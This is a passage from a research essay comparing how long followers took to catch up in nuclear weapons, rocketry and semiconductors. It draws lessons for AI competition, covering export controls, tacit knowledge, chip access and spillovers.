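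That is almost exactly when Hymans finds that projects started to take longer. Both findings can be right, because Kemp studied one step towards a bomb and Hymans timed the whole project. Kemp agrees that a state has to know how to run a research programme, but he thinks this requirement will stop only a few countries, while Hymans expects it to trouble most developing ones.

Kemp would keep the controls because they still hold back more advanced centrifuges and other ways of making bomb material, and they add to the difficulties of badly run programmes such as Libya's. But he argues that controls alone cannot stop countries from getting a bomb, and that governments should pay more attention to why countries want one.

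### Countries that could have built a bomb but did not

Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and South Africa built about half a dozen and dismantled them, according to Knox and Squassoni (2021). Far more countries could probably have built them. Sagan (2010), in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, quotes a Greenpeace claim that 35 to 40 countries could do so within months. That seems much too short given how long past projects have taken, but certainly more than nine countries are capable of building them.

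Italy and Sweden developed centrifuges but did not go on to build nuclear weapons. Kemp thinks most such countries are content with being able to build a bomb, because they value their ties with the United States and other opponents of proliferation more than having one. The slow spread of nuclear weapons is therefore poor evidence that the technology was hard to obtain.

It also helps reconcile Hymans with the observers who, as Knox and Squassoni report, mostly credit the treaty with halting the spread. The treaty may have persuaded many capable countries not to try. Isolated and badly governed states would then make up a larger share of those that still tried, which would raise the average time to a bomb even if building one had become easier.

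### Knowledge that each country had to rebuild

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that making a bomb also depends on tacit knowledge. They conclude that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, part of the ability to make nuclear weapons would be lost, and a country that wanted them again would have to reinvent some of it.

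MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed American weapons designers, who said that a newcomer with a relevant physics background needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. By one count, the United States had only about fifty good designers in the late 1980s. MacKenzie acknowledges that the designers had a motive to stress their own judgement, because some were resisting a ban on nuclear tests.

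The history offers some independent support. The United States opened a second weapons laboratory, Livermore, in September 1952. Its staff could read the documents from Los Alamos, but their first three tests failed or fell far short, and their first success came in March 1955. Pakistan reportedly received a proven Chinese design and still needed several years to copy it.

But Livermore had deliberately tried new designs. The first tests in other countries all seem to have succeeded, and MacKenzie concedes that this is evidence against a strong version of the argument. The Soviet and British copies took longer than the original partly because both countries had to build plants with fewer resources, so a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only cause of the delay. In a 1995 newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, MacKenzie and Spinardi also accept that someone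 willing to take short cuts might make a crude bomb fairly quickly.

Dennis seems right to conclude, more modestly, that a lack of tacit knowledge rarely stops a programme but causes more early failures, raises costs and adds time. Tacit knowledge can also stop being scarce. Copying DNA in a laboratory once took a technician with "golden hands", but laboratories now buy a machine that does it.

### What carries over to AI

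A bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium, and the nearest equivalent in AI is advanced chips. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that chips are much harder to control, because people smuggle them, China can learn to make them, and better algorithms reduce the number needed. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue in their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that nuclear restrictions were at least somewhat enforceable because enriched uranium is hard to do without.

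The comparison between plutonium and chips holds better for training a model than for using one. A stolen training method is useless without chips, just as Fuchs's description was useless without plutonium, but stolen weights are a finished product. Weights also preserve a capability after the people who trained the model have left, so AI could not be "uninvented" as MacKenzie and Spinardi suggest bombs could be.

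The 1945 bomb was a fixed target for followers, and even an old, crude bomb transforms a country's strategic position. AI Frontiers contrasts this with AI, whose strategic value rises gradually with performance. AI's value does rise this way in competition between companies or armies, but the nuclear record is more relevant to dangers that arise once AI reaches a fixed level of capability.

The biggest difference between nuclear weapons and AI is probably who tries to catch up. Hymans counts only 17 dedicated nuclear weapons projects in history, and each needed a government's decision. The followers' late starts account for most of the lags in the table. Without its late start, France would have lagged by two years instead of fifteen. AI followers are already working and have customers waiting, so they rarely need an event like Hiroshima to persuade them to start.

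Another reason to expect shorter lags in AI than in the nuclear record is that AI leaders sell access to their models, which followers can distil. Nuclear powers gave the public no such access to their bombs, so the Soviet Union had to recruit spies and wait for their reports.

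## Catch-up in rocketry

A rocket launch is hard to hide, so followers have usually known that a capability was possible. They still took from four months to fifty years to match it. Each lag in the table runs from the leader's first successful flight to the follower's.

| Capability | Leader | Follower | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range ballistic missile | Germany, October 1942 | Soviet Union, October 1948 | 6 years |
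| Satellite | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
| Hydrogen-fuelled upper-stage engine | United States, November 1963 | India, January 2014 | 50 years |
| Landing the booster of an orbital rocket | SpaceX, December 2015 | Blue Origin, November 2025 | 9.9 years |
| Landing the booster of an orbital rocket | SpaceX, December 2015 | China, July 2026 | 10.6 years |

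### The V-2 and its Soviet copy

Germany's V-2 first flew successfully on 3 October 1942, covering 190 kilometres in about five minutes, according to Astronomy's *Oct. 3, 1942* (2025). The most powerful rockets the Allies built before 1945 had about 6% of the V-2's thrust.

When Germany collapsed, the United States took most of the valuable parts of its rocket program, including about 100 V-2s and more than 500 leading engineers. The Soviet Union recovered about a fifth as many missiles, so it rebuilt the production line in occupied Germany. By October 1946, over 700 Soviet specialists and at least 5,000 Germans were working there. That month, the Soviet authorities deported about 300 of the German rocket specialists to the Soviet Union.

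The Soviet Union launched its first V-2 from its own soil in October 1947. The second landed about 180 kilometres off target, and two Germans helped find the fault. The Soviet copy, the R-1, first flew successfully on 10 October 1948. Most of the R-1s launched that autumn flew the full distance, but only one hit the target area. A year later, 17 out of 20 hit the target area, and the army adopted the missile in November 1950.

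Stalin had ordered the copy in May 1946, so it took four and a half years to enter service. The Germans had needed about eight years, from the first designs in 1936 to the first attacks in 1944. The copy took a little over half as long as the original, which is somewhat quicker than the average Mansfield and colleagues found for industrial products. But the Soviet engineers had far more help than most imitators, because they could take apart complete missiles and question some of the original designers.

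Soviet industry was the main obstacle to building the R-1. Sergei Korolev, the chief designer, warned that the missile could not be made simply by copying German technology in Soviet materials. Whole branches of manufacturing were missing, and engineers sometimes searched their own belongings for springs and screws. By the time the R-1 worked properly, its range and accuracy were too poor to make it much use as a weapon. The defence publication War on the Rocks concludes that its real value was the experience Soviet engineers gained from building it.

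Soviet engineers soon went beyond copying. In January 1947 Korolev had asked to start on the R-2, a missile with twice the range, but Stalin wanted the copy first. An experimental R-2 flew in September 1949, less than a year after the R-1's first success. The finished version did badly at first, and all twelve missiles launched in late 1950 failed to meet their main objectives. In August 1957 Korolev's R-7 became the first missile to fly an intercontinental distance.

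The Germans had little to do with these later missiles. Soviet officials moved them to an island in a lake and asked them for designs but never built any. Zak notes in *R-1 rocket* that one of these designs was expected to perform generally better than the R-1. By the end of 1953, nearly all the Germans had gone home. The CIA concluded in 1960 that the Germans had saved the Soviet Union a great deal of time but that it could have succeeded without them.

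Germany after 1945 is an unusually clear example of a leader that stopped advancing. As in Gan's model, the follower got most of the way to the leader's level through spillovers but needed its own research to go further.

The United States received more of Germany's rocket knowledge than the Soviet Union did, and according to Smithsonian Magazine it launched more than 70 V-2s by 1952. Yet its first intercontinental missile, Atlas, did not fly its full range until November 1958, 15 months after the Soviet R-7. Korolev's deputy, Vasily Mishin, later explained that the Americans needed such a missile less because their bombers could already reach the Soviet Union from bases in Europe.

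### Sputnik and Explorer 1

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on 4 October 1957. The United States launched Explorer 1 on 31 January 1958, 119 days later. These two dates alone don't show that a capable country could copy a satellite launch in four months.

In the summer of 1955, the US and Soviet governments both announced plans to launch a satellite. In September 1956 the US Army launched a Jupiter-C rocket that could probably have put a small satellite into orbit if its last stage had carried fuel. But the US government had given the job to the Navy's Vanguard programme, whose rocket grew out of an earlier one called Viking. According to Smithsonian Magazine, Viking was built for science, while the rockets that launched Sputnik and Explorer 1 both began as weapons.

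After Sputnik, the U.S. government let the Army prepare a satellite alongside the Navy's. The Navy's first attempt exploded on the launch pad in December, and the Army reached orbit less than three months after getting permission. The government already had the rocket the Army used, but agreed to use it for a satellite only after Sputnik. If it had decided differently in 1955 or 1956, the United States might have reached orbit first.

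The four-month gap between Sputnik and Explorer 1 also understates how far the United States trailed in lifting power. Explorer 1 weighed 14 kilograms, while Sputnik weighed 84 and a second Soviet satellite, launched in November 1957, weighed about 500. The 15-month lag in intercontinental missiles better reflects how far behind the Americans were in large rockets.

A short lag is weak evidence of fast spillovers. An estimate of δ from Sputnik and Explorer 1 alone would be very high, although the Americans had learned almost nothing from the Soviet rocket. The four months between o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1 present the same problem, because DeepSeek already had most of what it needed.

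### The Missile Technology Control Regime

In 1987 the G7 countries set up the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal agreement to limit exports of missiles and the technology to make them. It now has 35 members. Its strictest controls cover rockets that can carry at least 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres or more. The V-2 carried twice that load about as far, so the G7 countries were trying to restrict a capability that was already 45 years old.

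The political scientist Dinshaw Mistry found in *Containing Missile Proliferation* (2003) that results varied by country. Argentina, Egypt and Iraq had been developing the Condor II missile with help from European companies. The controls cut off much of that help, and Argentina abandoned the project under American pressure. South Africa also gave up its long-range rockets. Brazil and India kept their space rockets but took longer to develop them. North Korea, Iran and Pakistan continued their missile programs with help from one another or from suppliers outside the regime.

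These outcomes do not show how much the controls achieved alone. Argentina and South Africa had reasons to stop that Iran and North Korea lacked. Argentina's new civilian government was short of money and wanted better relations with Washington, and South Africa was ending its nuclear programme at about the same time. Export controls seem to have worked best on countries already unsure whether they wanted missiles, much as with nuclear weapons. They also worked only while the members were the main suppliers, because buyers no longer needed a European company once North Korea could make missiles to sell.

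### India's cryogenic engine

India's space programme shows how hard it is to work out the delay even when the dates are well known. In January 1991 India agreed to buy two cryogenic engines from the Soviet Union, along with the technology to make more. The engines, which burn liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen, were for the upper stage of the GSLV, a rocket for launching heavy communications satellites.

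The United States said the deal broke the missile regime's rules and in May 1992 imposed two years of sanctions on both space agencies. In July 1993 Russia backed out of transferring the technology but agreed to sell India extra finished engines. India began developing its own engines in 1994. The first one failed in flight in April 2010, and the second succeeded on 5 January 2014.

India succeeded twenty and a half years after Russia withdrew. The withdrawal delayed India by less than that, because India would have needed time to master the technology even with Russian help.

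The rocket's schedule limits how much delay the restriction could have caused. The GSLV first flew in April 2001, with a Russian engine. If an Indian engine would otherwise have been ready by then, the restriction delayed India by nearly 13 years. The delay could be longer if the dispute also held up the rocket itself.

An earlier technology transfer suggests a much shorter delay. In 1974 a French company agreed to share the technology of its Viking engine, and India's version, Vikas, first flew in 1993, 19 years later. If the Russian transfer had also taken 19 years, India would have flown its own cryogenic engine in 2010, which would mean the restriction delayed it by about four years.

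Export controls probably delayed India by closer to four years than 13. India had never built a large cryogenic engine, and the failure in 2010 alone set it back by almost four years. Other delays had nothing to do with the controls. In 1994 police arrested Nambi Narayanan, who led the cryogenic work, on spying charges that investigators later found to be false. And as long as India had Russian engines, which it flew six times between 2001 and 2010, it could launch satellites without an engine of its own.

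The purchased engines may even have helped India catch up. The Indian engine is the same length as the Russian one, has similar thrust and uses the same cycle. This is partly because both had to fit the same rocket, but Indian engineers had also spent years testing and flying the Russian version. India's next cryogenic engine was more than twice as powerful and succeeded on its first flight, in 2017.

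The restriction seems to have done very little to slow India's missiles, if that was its aim. The cryogenic engine's fuel, liquid hydrogen, has to stay extremely cold and is impractical to keep in a missile that must be ready to launch. India developed its long-range missiles with solid fuel, and in April 2012 it tested one with a range of over 5,000 kilometres, almost two years before its cryogenic engine worked. In 2016 it joined the regime that had blocked the engine. The delay, whether it was four years or 13, mostly affected satellites.

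### Reusable boosters

A booster is the large first stage of a rocket, and until 2015 companies threw it away after every orbital launch. SpaceX landed one in December 2015 and broadcast the landing live. Competitors could see that it was possible and roughly how it worked, but none of them landed a booster after an orbital launch for almost ten years.

Blue Origin's orbital rocket, New Glenn, did not fly until January 2025, about five years later than planned, although the company had seemed well placed to follow SpaceX. A month before SpaceX's landing, it had landed New Shepard, a smaller rocket that reaches space but not orbit (Weitering, Howell and Malik, 2026, *On this day in space! Nov. 23, 2015*). It also had money from Jeff Bezos, who said in 2017 that he was selling about $1 billion of Amazon shares a year to fund it.

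Blue Origin's New Glenn booster landed on its second attempt, on 13 November 2025. By then SpaceX had made 532 successful landings, according to Wicho's *Blue Origin consigue recuperar la primera etapa de su cohete New Glenn* (2025).

In May 2026 an explosion during a test damaged New Glenn's launch site in Florida. Repairs have been slow, and in November Washenko reported in *Blue Origin's New Glenn launch delay will continue into 2027* (2026) that the rocket would not fly again in 2026. Blue Origin was aiming for January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Blue Origin Targets January 2027 for Next New Glenn Flight, Reuters Reports* (2026).

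In the meantime, China recovered boosters from two orbital rockets. On 10 July 2026, a state-built Long March 10B launched a satellite on its first flight, and its booster landed on a net-like device at sea. China planned to reuse the booster by the end of the year (Wall, 2026, *Making history! China lands rocket during an orbital launch for 1st time*). On 19 August, the private company LandSpace landed the booster of its Zhuque-3 rocket on the ground, about 390 kilometres from the launch site (*China becomes first to recover orbital rockets using two methods*, 2026). At least five other Chinese rockets could soon become reusable, according to *China recovered its first reusable rocket and showed a new way* (2026).

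#### Why it took ten years

American export rules bar companies from sharing rocket technology with China. This may have slowed the Chinese programmes, but it probably explains little of the ten-year lag behind SpaceX. Blue Origin is an American company, free to hire engineers from SpaceX and buy from the same suppliers, yet it landed an orbital booster only eight months before China did.

A better explanation is that many rivals did not think reusable boosters were worth building. SpaceX had shown that a booster could land, but this did not prove that reusing it would save money. The company first reflew a booster in March 2017. In 2018 Alain Charmeau, then head of the European rocket maker ArianeGroup, told *Der Spiegel* that if each rocket could fly ten times, his factories would have to build only about one a year. Europe did not launch often enough for reuse to look attractive.

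SpaceX solved this problem by becoming its own biggest customer. From 2019 it launched thousands of Starlink internet satellites, and Chinese organisations then planned similar networks that would need cheap, frequent launches. LandSpace announced Zhuque-3 in late 2023 and landed its booster less than three years later, while SpaceX took about four years from announcing its plans for reusable rockets to landing its first orbital booster. As in the nuclear record, much of the follower's lag came from starting late.

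Demand also pays for practice. SpaceX tested landings on flights that customers had paid for, after the booster had done its job. The company would otherwise have thrown the booster away, so it lost little in a crash. Blue Origin had no orbital flights to practise on until 2025, and its money and experience with New Shepard could not make up for that. Over a few hundred landings, a company learns which parts wear out and which faults matter, and its rivals cannot learn this by watching a video.

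Test facilities matter for the same reason. One explosion has delayed Blue Origin by about eight months, because New Glenn has no other launch site in service. The Soviet Union had to build test stands and a launch range before it could fly the R-1, while the US Army in 1957 already had a tested rocket and a launch site.

AI followers have fewer of these problems. They already have customers, and a failed training run wastes time and money but doesn't destroy the data centre, so they can try again as soon as they have chips. Ten years is therefore far too long a forecast for copying a new AI method. A follower that cannot get enough chips is more like Blue Origin, because it may know what to do and still be unable to practise.

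## Catch-up in semiconductors

Unlike countries that wanted an atomic bomb, chipmakers trying to catch up are chasing a moving target. The leaders have doubled the number of transistors (tiny electronic switches) on a chip about every two years since the 1960s, so a follower that perfectly copies today's best chip will have an old design by the time its factory is running. This makes chips a closer parallel to AI than bombs or rockets are. Chips also come in regular generations, so a follower's lag in years can be compared across them.

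Japan and South Korea overtook the United States in memory chips. The Soviet Union never caught up, and China has not yet done so in the most advanced chips.

### Soviet copies of American chips

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc. Its lists of restricted goods came to include advanced chips and the machines that make them.

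Two American engineers, Joel Barr and Alfred Sarant, helped the Soviet chip industry from the start. They had worked on secret American radar projects and belonged to the Rosenberg spy ring, but escaped before they could be arrested. According to Asia Times, Nikita Khrushchev took up their proposal for an electronics centre and made Zelenograd, near Moscow, the main site of the effort to catch up with the United States.

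In *Chip War* (2022), the historian Chris Miller describes how the official in charge of Soviet electronics ordered engineers to copy a Texas Instruments chip exactly within three months. Miller thinks this policy ensured that the industry stayed behind. A copier can learn from a stolen chip what the leader could make when it was stolen, but very little about how to make millions of them. While the copier works that out, the leader moves on to the next generation.

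In a document that seems to date from the early 1980s, the CIA estimated that Soviet microelectronics trailed American and Japanese technology by about five years, down from ten in the mid-1970s. Every Soviet integrated circuit built on a single piece of silicon was a copy of an American design. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union also acquired thousands of pieces of Western chipmaking equipment, worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and used Western technology to equip Zelenograd from scratch.

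The CIA was arguing for tighter controls, so it had a reason to stress how fast the Soviet Union was gaining. But a national intelligence estimate, described in the CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II* (1983), gave a similar lag of about five years for military technology in general, and as much as 15 years in some important areas of computing.

Technology clearly leaked through CoCom's export controls. A National Academies panel found that Soviet agents stole technology and had civilian products with military uses shipped to buyers the exporting country had not approved. If the CIA's figures are right, the Soviet Union halved its lag in less than ten years while the controls were in force.

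The Soviet Union had far more trouble with production. The CIA's *Production of Computers in the USSR* (1971) estimated that Soviet factories made about 800 computers in 1970, compared with 16,000 in the United States. In March 1985 the agency subtitled another assessment, *Soviet Computer Technology*, "Little Prospect for Catching Up". The CIA blamed factories that sacrificed quality to meet quotas and managers who gained nothing by taking risks. Design institutes worked separately from factories, which sometimes had to redesign a product before they could make it. Some officials also worried that people would use computers against the state.

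None of these problems came from CoCom, so it is hard to say how much of the lag the controls caused. Janouch's *The Crisis in Soviet Computer Science* recounts a joke that Muscovites told in several versions, in which Japanese experts tell their Soviet hosts that they used to think the Soviet Union was 15 or 20 years behind but have now concluded that it is behind forever.

### Japan and Samsung

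Japan caught up by paying for a great deal of its own research. From 1976 to 1980, its largest electronics companies ran a government-supported joint laboratory that worked on the basic technology for million-bit memory chips. The Japanese industry history *半導体の歴史* gives more credit to two other laboratories that opened alongside it, one shared by Fujitsu, Hitachi and Mitsubishi Electric and the other by NEC and Toshiba. These two laboratories developed practical methods for the next two generations of chip, and continued without subsidies until 1986. Japanese companies held over 70% of the market for standard memory chips until around 1990.

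South Korea started later and further behind. Samsung bought a small company, Korea Semiconductor, in 1974, but did not commit to advanced memory until February 1983. It chose DRAM, the working memory in a computer. Manufacturers name DRAM chips by capacity, so a 64K chip holds about 64,000 bits, and each generation holds four times as much as the one before.

Samsung produced its first working 64K chip ten months later. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Byung-chul's Final Battle, 64K DRAM Developed After 9 Years*, this cut its lag behind the United States and Japan from ten years to four. The company had built its factory in six months instead of the usual two to three years.

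| DRAM generation | Samsung's position |
|---|---|
| 64K (December 1983) | About 4 years behind |
| 256K (October 1984) | About 3 years behind |
| 4M | Level with Japanese rivals on quality |
| 16M | Ahead of Japanese rivals for the first time |
| 64M (1992) | First in the world |
| 256M (August 1994) | First fully working chip in the world |

The lags in the first two rows come from *FAB / VOL. II*, and The Elec gives the positions for 4M and 16M. The dates are for working samples, which can come well before saleable products. The Asia Business Daily's *The Key Figures Behind Korea's D-RAM Success* dates the 256K chip later, to 1985, perhaps because that is when it was ready for customers such as IBM, whose quality tests it passed.

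For the first two generations, Samsung licensed the designs from Micron, a young American company, for a few million dollars, and manufacturing technology from Sharp in Japan. It could also buy the same chipmaking machines as its rivals, since no export control prevented it.

Samsung also hired Koreans who had trained in the United States. The Los Angeles Times (1994) described Lee Jong Gil, who had a doctorate from the University of Notre Dame and had worked at American electronics companies for six years when Samsung persuaded him to return from Silicon Valley. He joined a team of mostly American-trained Koreans and later headed the research centre that made the first 256M chip.

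Samsung could not use licensed technology to overtake the companies that licensed it. By the 4-megabit generation, DRAM makers had run out of room on the chip's surface and had to either stack parts of the memory cell upwards or dig trenches for them. Im reports in *How Did Samsung Become the DRAM Champion?* that Toshiba and other Japanese companies dug trenches, which performed better but were complicated to make. Samsung's chairman chose stacking because it was simpler. Defects in stacked cells were easier to find and repair, and Samsung caught up with its Japanese competitors.

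All of this cost a great deal of money before it earned any. According to ETRI, a Korean research institute, a new memory generation arrived about every three years and stopped being marketable after five or six. A company four years behind therefore had only a year or two to sell its chips. Prices were already collapsing in 1985, but Samsung kept investing through years of losses. In The Asia Business Daily's *DRAM Top Contributor Kwon Oh-hyun*, Kwon, who later ran the company, credits its owners' willingness to make large, risky decisions. Samsung was also somewhat lucky that a 1986 trade agreement between the United States and Japan pushed up the price of Japanese memory chips.

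Samsung became the biggest seller of DRAM in 1992 and kept that position until another Korean company, SK hynix, overtook it in early 2025. After taking the lead in DRAM, Samsung also took the lead in NAND, the memory that keeps data when the power is off. Shin (2015) notes that Toshiba developed new generations of NAND sooner in the 2000s, but Samsung mass-produced them sooner and won the market.

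### China's 7-nanometre chips

China struggles mainly with lithography, the step where a machine uses light to print a circuit's pattern on a silicon disc called a wafer. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nanometres, so they can print much finer patterns in a single exposure. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines, and since 2019 the Dutch government, under American pressure, has not let it ship any to China.

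Other restrictions followed. In late 2020 the phone and chip company Huawei lost access to TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that made its best chips. In October 2022 the United States stopped sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and of American equipment for advanced chip factories. The Netherlands began restricting exports of some of the better DUV machines in 2023.

SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, responded by using older DUV machines to print finer patterns. If a pattern is too fine to print in one exposure, a factory can split it into several coarser patterns and print them one after another. Each extra exposure takes time and has to line up with the others to within a few nanometres.

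The table compares SMIC with TSMC. The names of the generations are labels, not measurements of any part of the chip.

| Generation | TSMC in mass production | SMIC | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 or 16 nanometres | 2015 | Late 2019 | About 4 years |
| 7 nanometres | 2018 | 2022 | About 4 years |
| 6 nanometres | 2020 | Late 2025, in density | About 5 years |
| 5 nanometres | 2020 | Not yet in mass production | Over 6 years so far |

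The dates for 7 nanometres are from The Standard's *News of SMICs bid to double 7 nm chip production*. They slightly understate SMIC's lag, because its first 7-nanometre chips were small, simple ones for mining bitcoin. A phone processor followed in 2023, made with an improved process that analysts considered a close copy of TSMC's, according to heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*.

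SMIC's third version, N+3, appeared in late 2025 in Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone chip. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, cut open one of the chips and found that N+3 packs transistors about as densely as TSMC's 6-nanometre process. N+3 needs many more exposures to reach that density, costs more and is harder to control. The chip performs like three-year-old Android flagships and is less efficient. Apple's low-power core is 20% faster than Huawei's main core and uses 1 watt instead of 4.5, though part of that difference comes from Huawei's core design.

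The EUV ban did not stop SMIC from reaching 7 nanometres, because chips at that level can be made without EUV, as TSMC's first ones were. It has probably delayed SMIC's next step, to 5 nanometres. If SMIC had stayed four years behind TSMC, it would have been mass-producing 5-nanometre chips in about 2024, so the controls may already have delayed it by more than two years. That assumes SMIC would have kept pace without the controls, which nobody can check. Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than a 5-nanometre equivalent before the end of the decade, by which time TSMC should be making 1.4-nanometre chips.

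### From one working chip to millions

A teardown shows that a factory made at least one good chip. It cannot show how many bad ones the factory threw away. Under a standard approximation, the share of chips without a defect is

yield = e^(−DA)

where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the chip's area. Phone processors are small, but AI chips are among the largest that anyone makes, so the same factory does much worse at them. Epoch AI thinks this is why Huawei built its 2026 AI chip, the Ascend 950, from two pieces of silicon of about 4 square centimetres each, where the previous model had two of about 6.65. With 0.2 defects per square centimetre, a number chosen only for illustration, 45% of the smaller pieces would work and 26% of the larger ones.

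SMIC's actual yields are secret, but its reported yields are poor. According to Tom's Hardware, about four in five of the AI chips SMIC makes for the Chinese company Cambricon fail to meet specifications. At that 20% yield, SMIC needs three times as many wafers as a factory with a 60% yield to make the same number of usable chips. Lapedus reported in *Can China Make 5nm Chips?* that SMIC could already make 5-nanometre chips, but only in small quantities and with poor yields.

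Estimates of China's advanced wafer output vary widely. In February, TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cited a figure of fewer than 20,000 wafers, presumably a month, and a target of 100,000 in one to two years. SemiAnalysis had forecast 60,000 a month in 2026 for SMIC alone, and called that conservative. A second manufacturer, Hua Hong, may add several thousand a month by the end of the year, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*.

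SMIC's financial results don't show which estimate of its advanced-chip output is right, because they combine all generations of chips. Wen (2026), in *大赚28.5亿元！中芯国际，最新季度业绩公布*, reports that SMIC sold 3.03 million wafers in the third quarter and used 97.3% of its capacity. SMIC counts in 8-inch wafers, so its sales equal about 450,000 wafers a month in the 12-inch size used for advanced chips. Advanced chips would make up about 4% of that total on the lower estimate and 13% on the higher one. The total would look much the same even if nearly all of SMIC's growth came from ordinary chips for cars and appliances.

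Analysts also disagree about what limits China's production of AI chips. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, think it is SMIC's capacity. Epoch AI thinks it is high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of DRAM that feed data to an AI chip. Chinese companies had stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before the United States restricted them in December 2024, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out this year. Epoch estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026. Half will use a slower kind of memory, only 240,000 will use Chinese high-bandwidth memory, and most of the rest will rely on foreign parts that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled.

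Nvidia will make about 5.9 million AI chips in the same year, and they are much more powerful than Huawei's. Epoch estimates that the total computing power of Huawei's output will be less than 4% of Nvidia's. If Huawei had to rely entirely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its share could stay around 1% through 2028.

Huawei's best AI chip is about four years behind Nvidia's, and Epoch expects the lag to stay at three to four years until at least 2030. Over the next year, however, Nvidia's capability advantage per chip should grow from about 7 times to 17.5 times. Measuring the lag only in years would therefore miss most of its effect on China's computing power.

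The memory shortage may ease. According to *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026), the Chinese memory maker CXMT reported third-quarter revenue seven times as high as a year earlier. Its output grew much less than its revenue, because a worldwide shortage had pushed up prices, but the company also said its yields were improving. CXMT can buy many of the machines it needs, and DRAM depends less on EUV than the most advanced processors do, so CXMT's position is closer than SMIC's to Samsung's in the 1980s.

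### Chinese lithography machines

SMIC has relied mostly on foreign machines for its progress so far. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC developed N+3 using equipment from before 2022, along with some domestic tools. Export controls on machines hinder a factory's expansion more than its current production, because they leave the installed machines in place.

In July 2026 a state-owned company, Aishengna, began making China's first immersion DUV machines, which put a layer of water between the lens and the wafer to print finer patterns. The Standard's *China starts production of home grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (2026) says the company planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while ASML installs about 130 a year. The first machines are for testing on production lines, and Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026) notes that no outsider has seen how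 fast or accurate they are. They need Japanese components, which a future export control could cut off.

SMIC had been testing an earlier prototype since September 2025. The *Financial Times* compared it with a machine that ASML introduced in 2008, which implies a lag of about 17 years, several times SMIC's lag in chips. If China had to make its chips with its own machines, the lag in chips would presumably grow towards the lag in machines, at least for a while. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would push China towards using its own machines by stopping foreign companies from servicing the DUV machines that leading Chinese chipmakers already have.

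EUV is further off. In early 2025, a laboratory in Shenzhen completed a prototype that generates EUV light, but as of August 2026 the prototype had not made a chip. The government wants chips from it by 2028, but people involved in the project consider 2030 more realistic. Even 2028 would be nine years after TSMC began mass production with EUV in 2019.

In October a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, unveiled another EUV light source, with 90% of its components made in China. It produces 15 watts, according to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026), while ASML's production sources deliver about 600. A weaker source takes longer to expose each wafer, so a machine that prints a perfect pattern can still be too slow for a factory. Langdao Silex promises a commercial product in three to five years. Experts interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML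 remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China will have a viable EUV machine within ten years. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho, said he had yet to hear of anyone using an older type of lithography machine, which China announced years ago, in mass production.

China is doing better with other equipment. Domestic suppliers won 35% of Chinese factories' spending on equipment in 2025, up from about 10% three years earlier. Their share passed 40% in etching and thin-film deposition, but was only 18% in lithography, mostly for older kinds of chip.

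### Does complexity make copying harder?

Gilli and Gilli, in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), argue that copying a modern weapon saves little time or money because so many of its parts depend on one another. Many scholars of international relations have assumed that rising countries catch up easily because they can copy what others paid to develop. Gilli and Gilli argue that this was once true of weapons but stopped being true as weapons became exponentially more complex.

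Gilli and Gilli compare two rising powers, Germany before the First World War and China today. Britain commissioned HMS *Dreadnought*, the battleship that made older ones obsolete, in December 1906, and Germany's first equivalent entered service less than three years later. China has struggled for much longer to build fighters that rival America's. Its J-20 stealth fighter entered service in 2017, more than 11 years after the American F-22, and Gilli and Gilli do not think it is as good.

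Small flaws matter more in such machines. *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) gives the example of an engine with a 0.1% chance of failing, which is too high for a single-engine fighter. A War on the Rocks article by the same writers argues that much of the know-how behind new weapons is tacit and hard to pass on, even with modern communications.

Some of the difference between three years and eleven may be due to the followers rather than the weapons, because Germany in 1906 was already one of the world's leading industrial countries, with shipyards and steelworks to match Britain's, while China began its effort from much further behind. An essay in China-US Focus takes the opposing view that imitation could let China produce weapons faster, more cheaply and in larger numbers than the United States, though it accepts that a latecomer can waste this opportunity.

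Samsung's rise is harder to explain with Gilli and Gilli's argument. Memory chip capacity grew about 4,000-fold between the 64K and 256M generations, and the chips became much harder to make, yet Samsung went from four years behind to first. But Samsung could buy machines that already contained much of the industry's know-how, whereas nobody sells a rival air force the equipment and training to make the best jet engines. Complexity seems to slow followers most when they cannot buy the difficult parts, which has been SMIC's position since it lost access to EUV.

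### Spillovers and own research

In Gan's terms, the Soviet Union had high spillovers and weak research of its own. A follower that does no research ends up 1/δ years behind a moving leader, where δ is the share of the gap that spillovers close each year. A ten-year lag therefore implies that spillovers closed about 10% of the gap each year, and a five-year lag about 20%. Better smuggling could have shortened the lag, but it could not have put the Soviet Union ahead.

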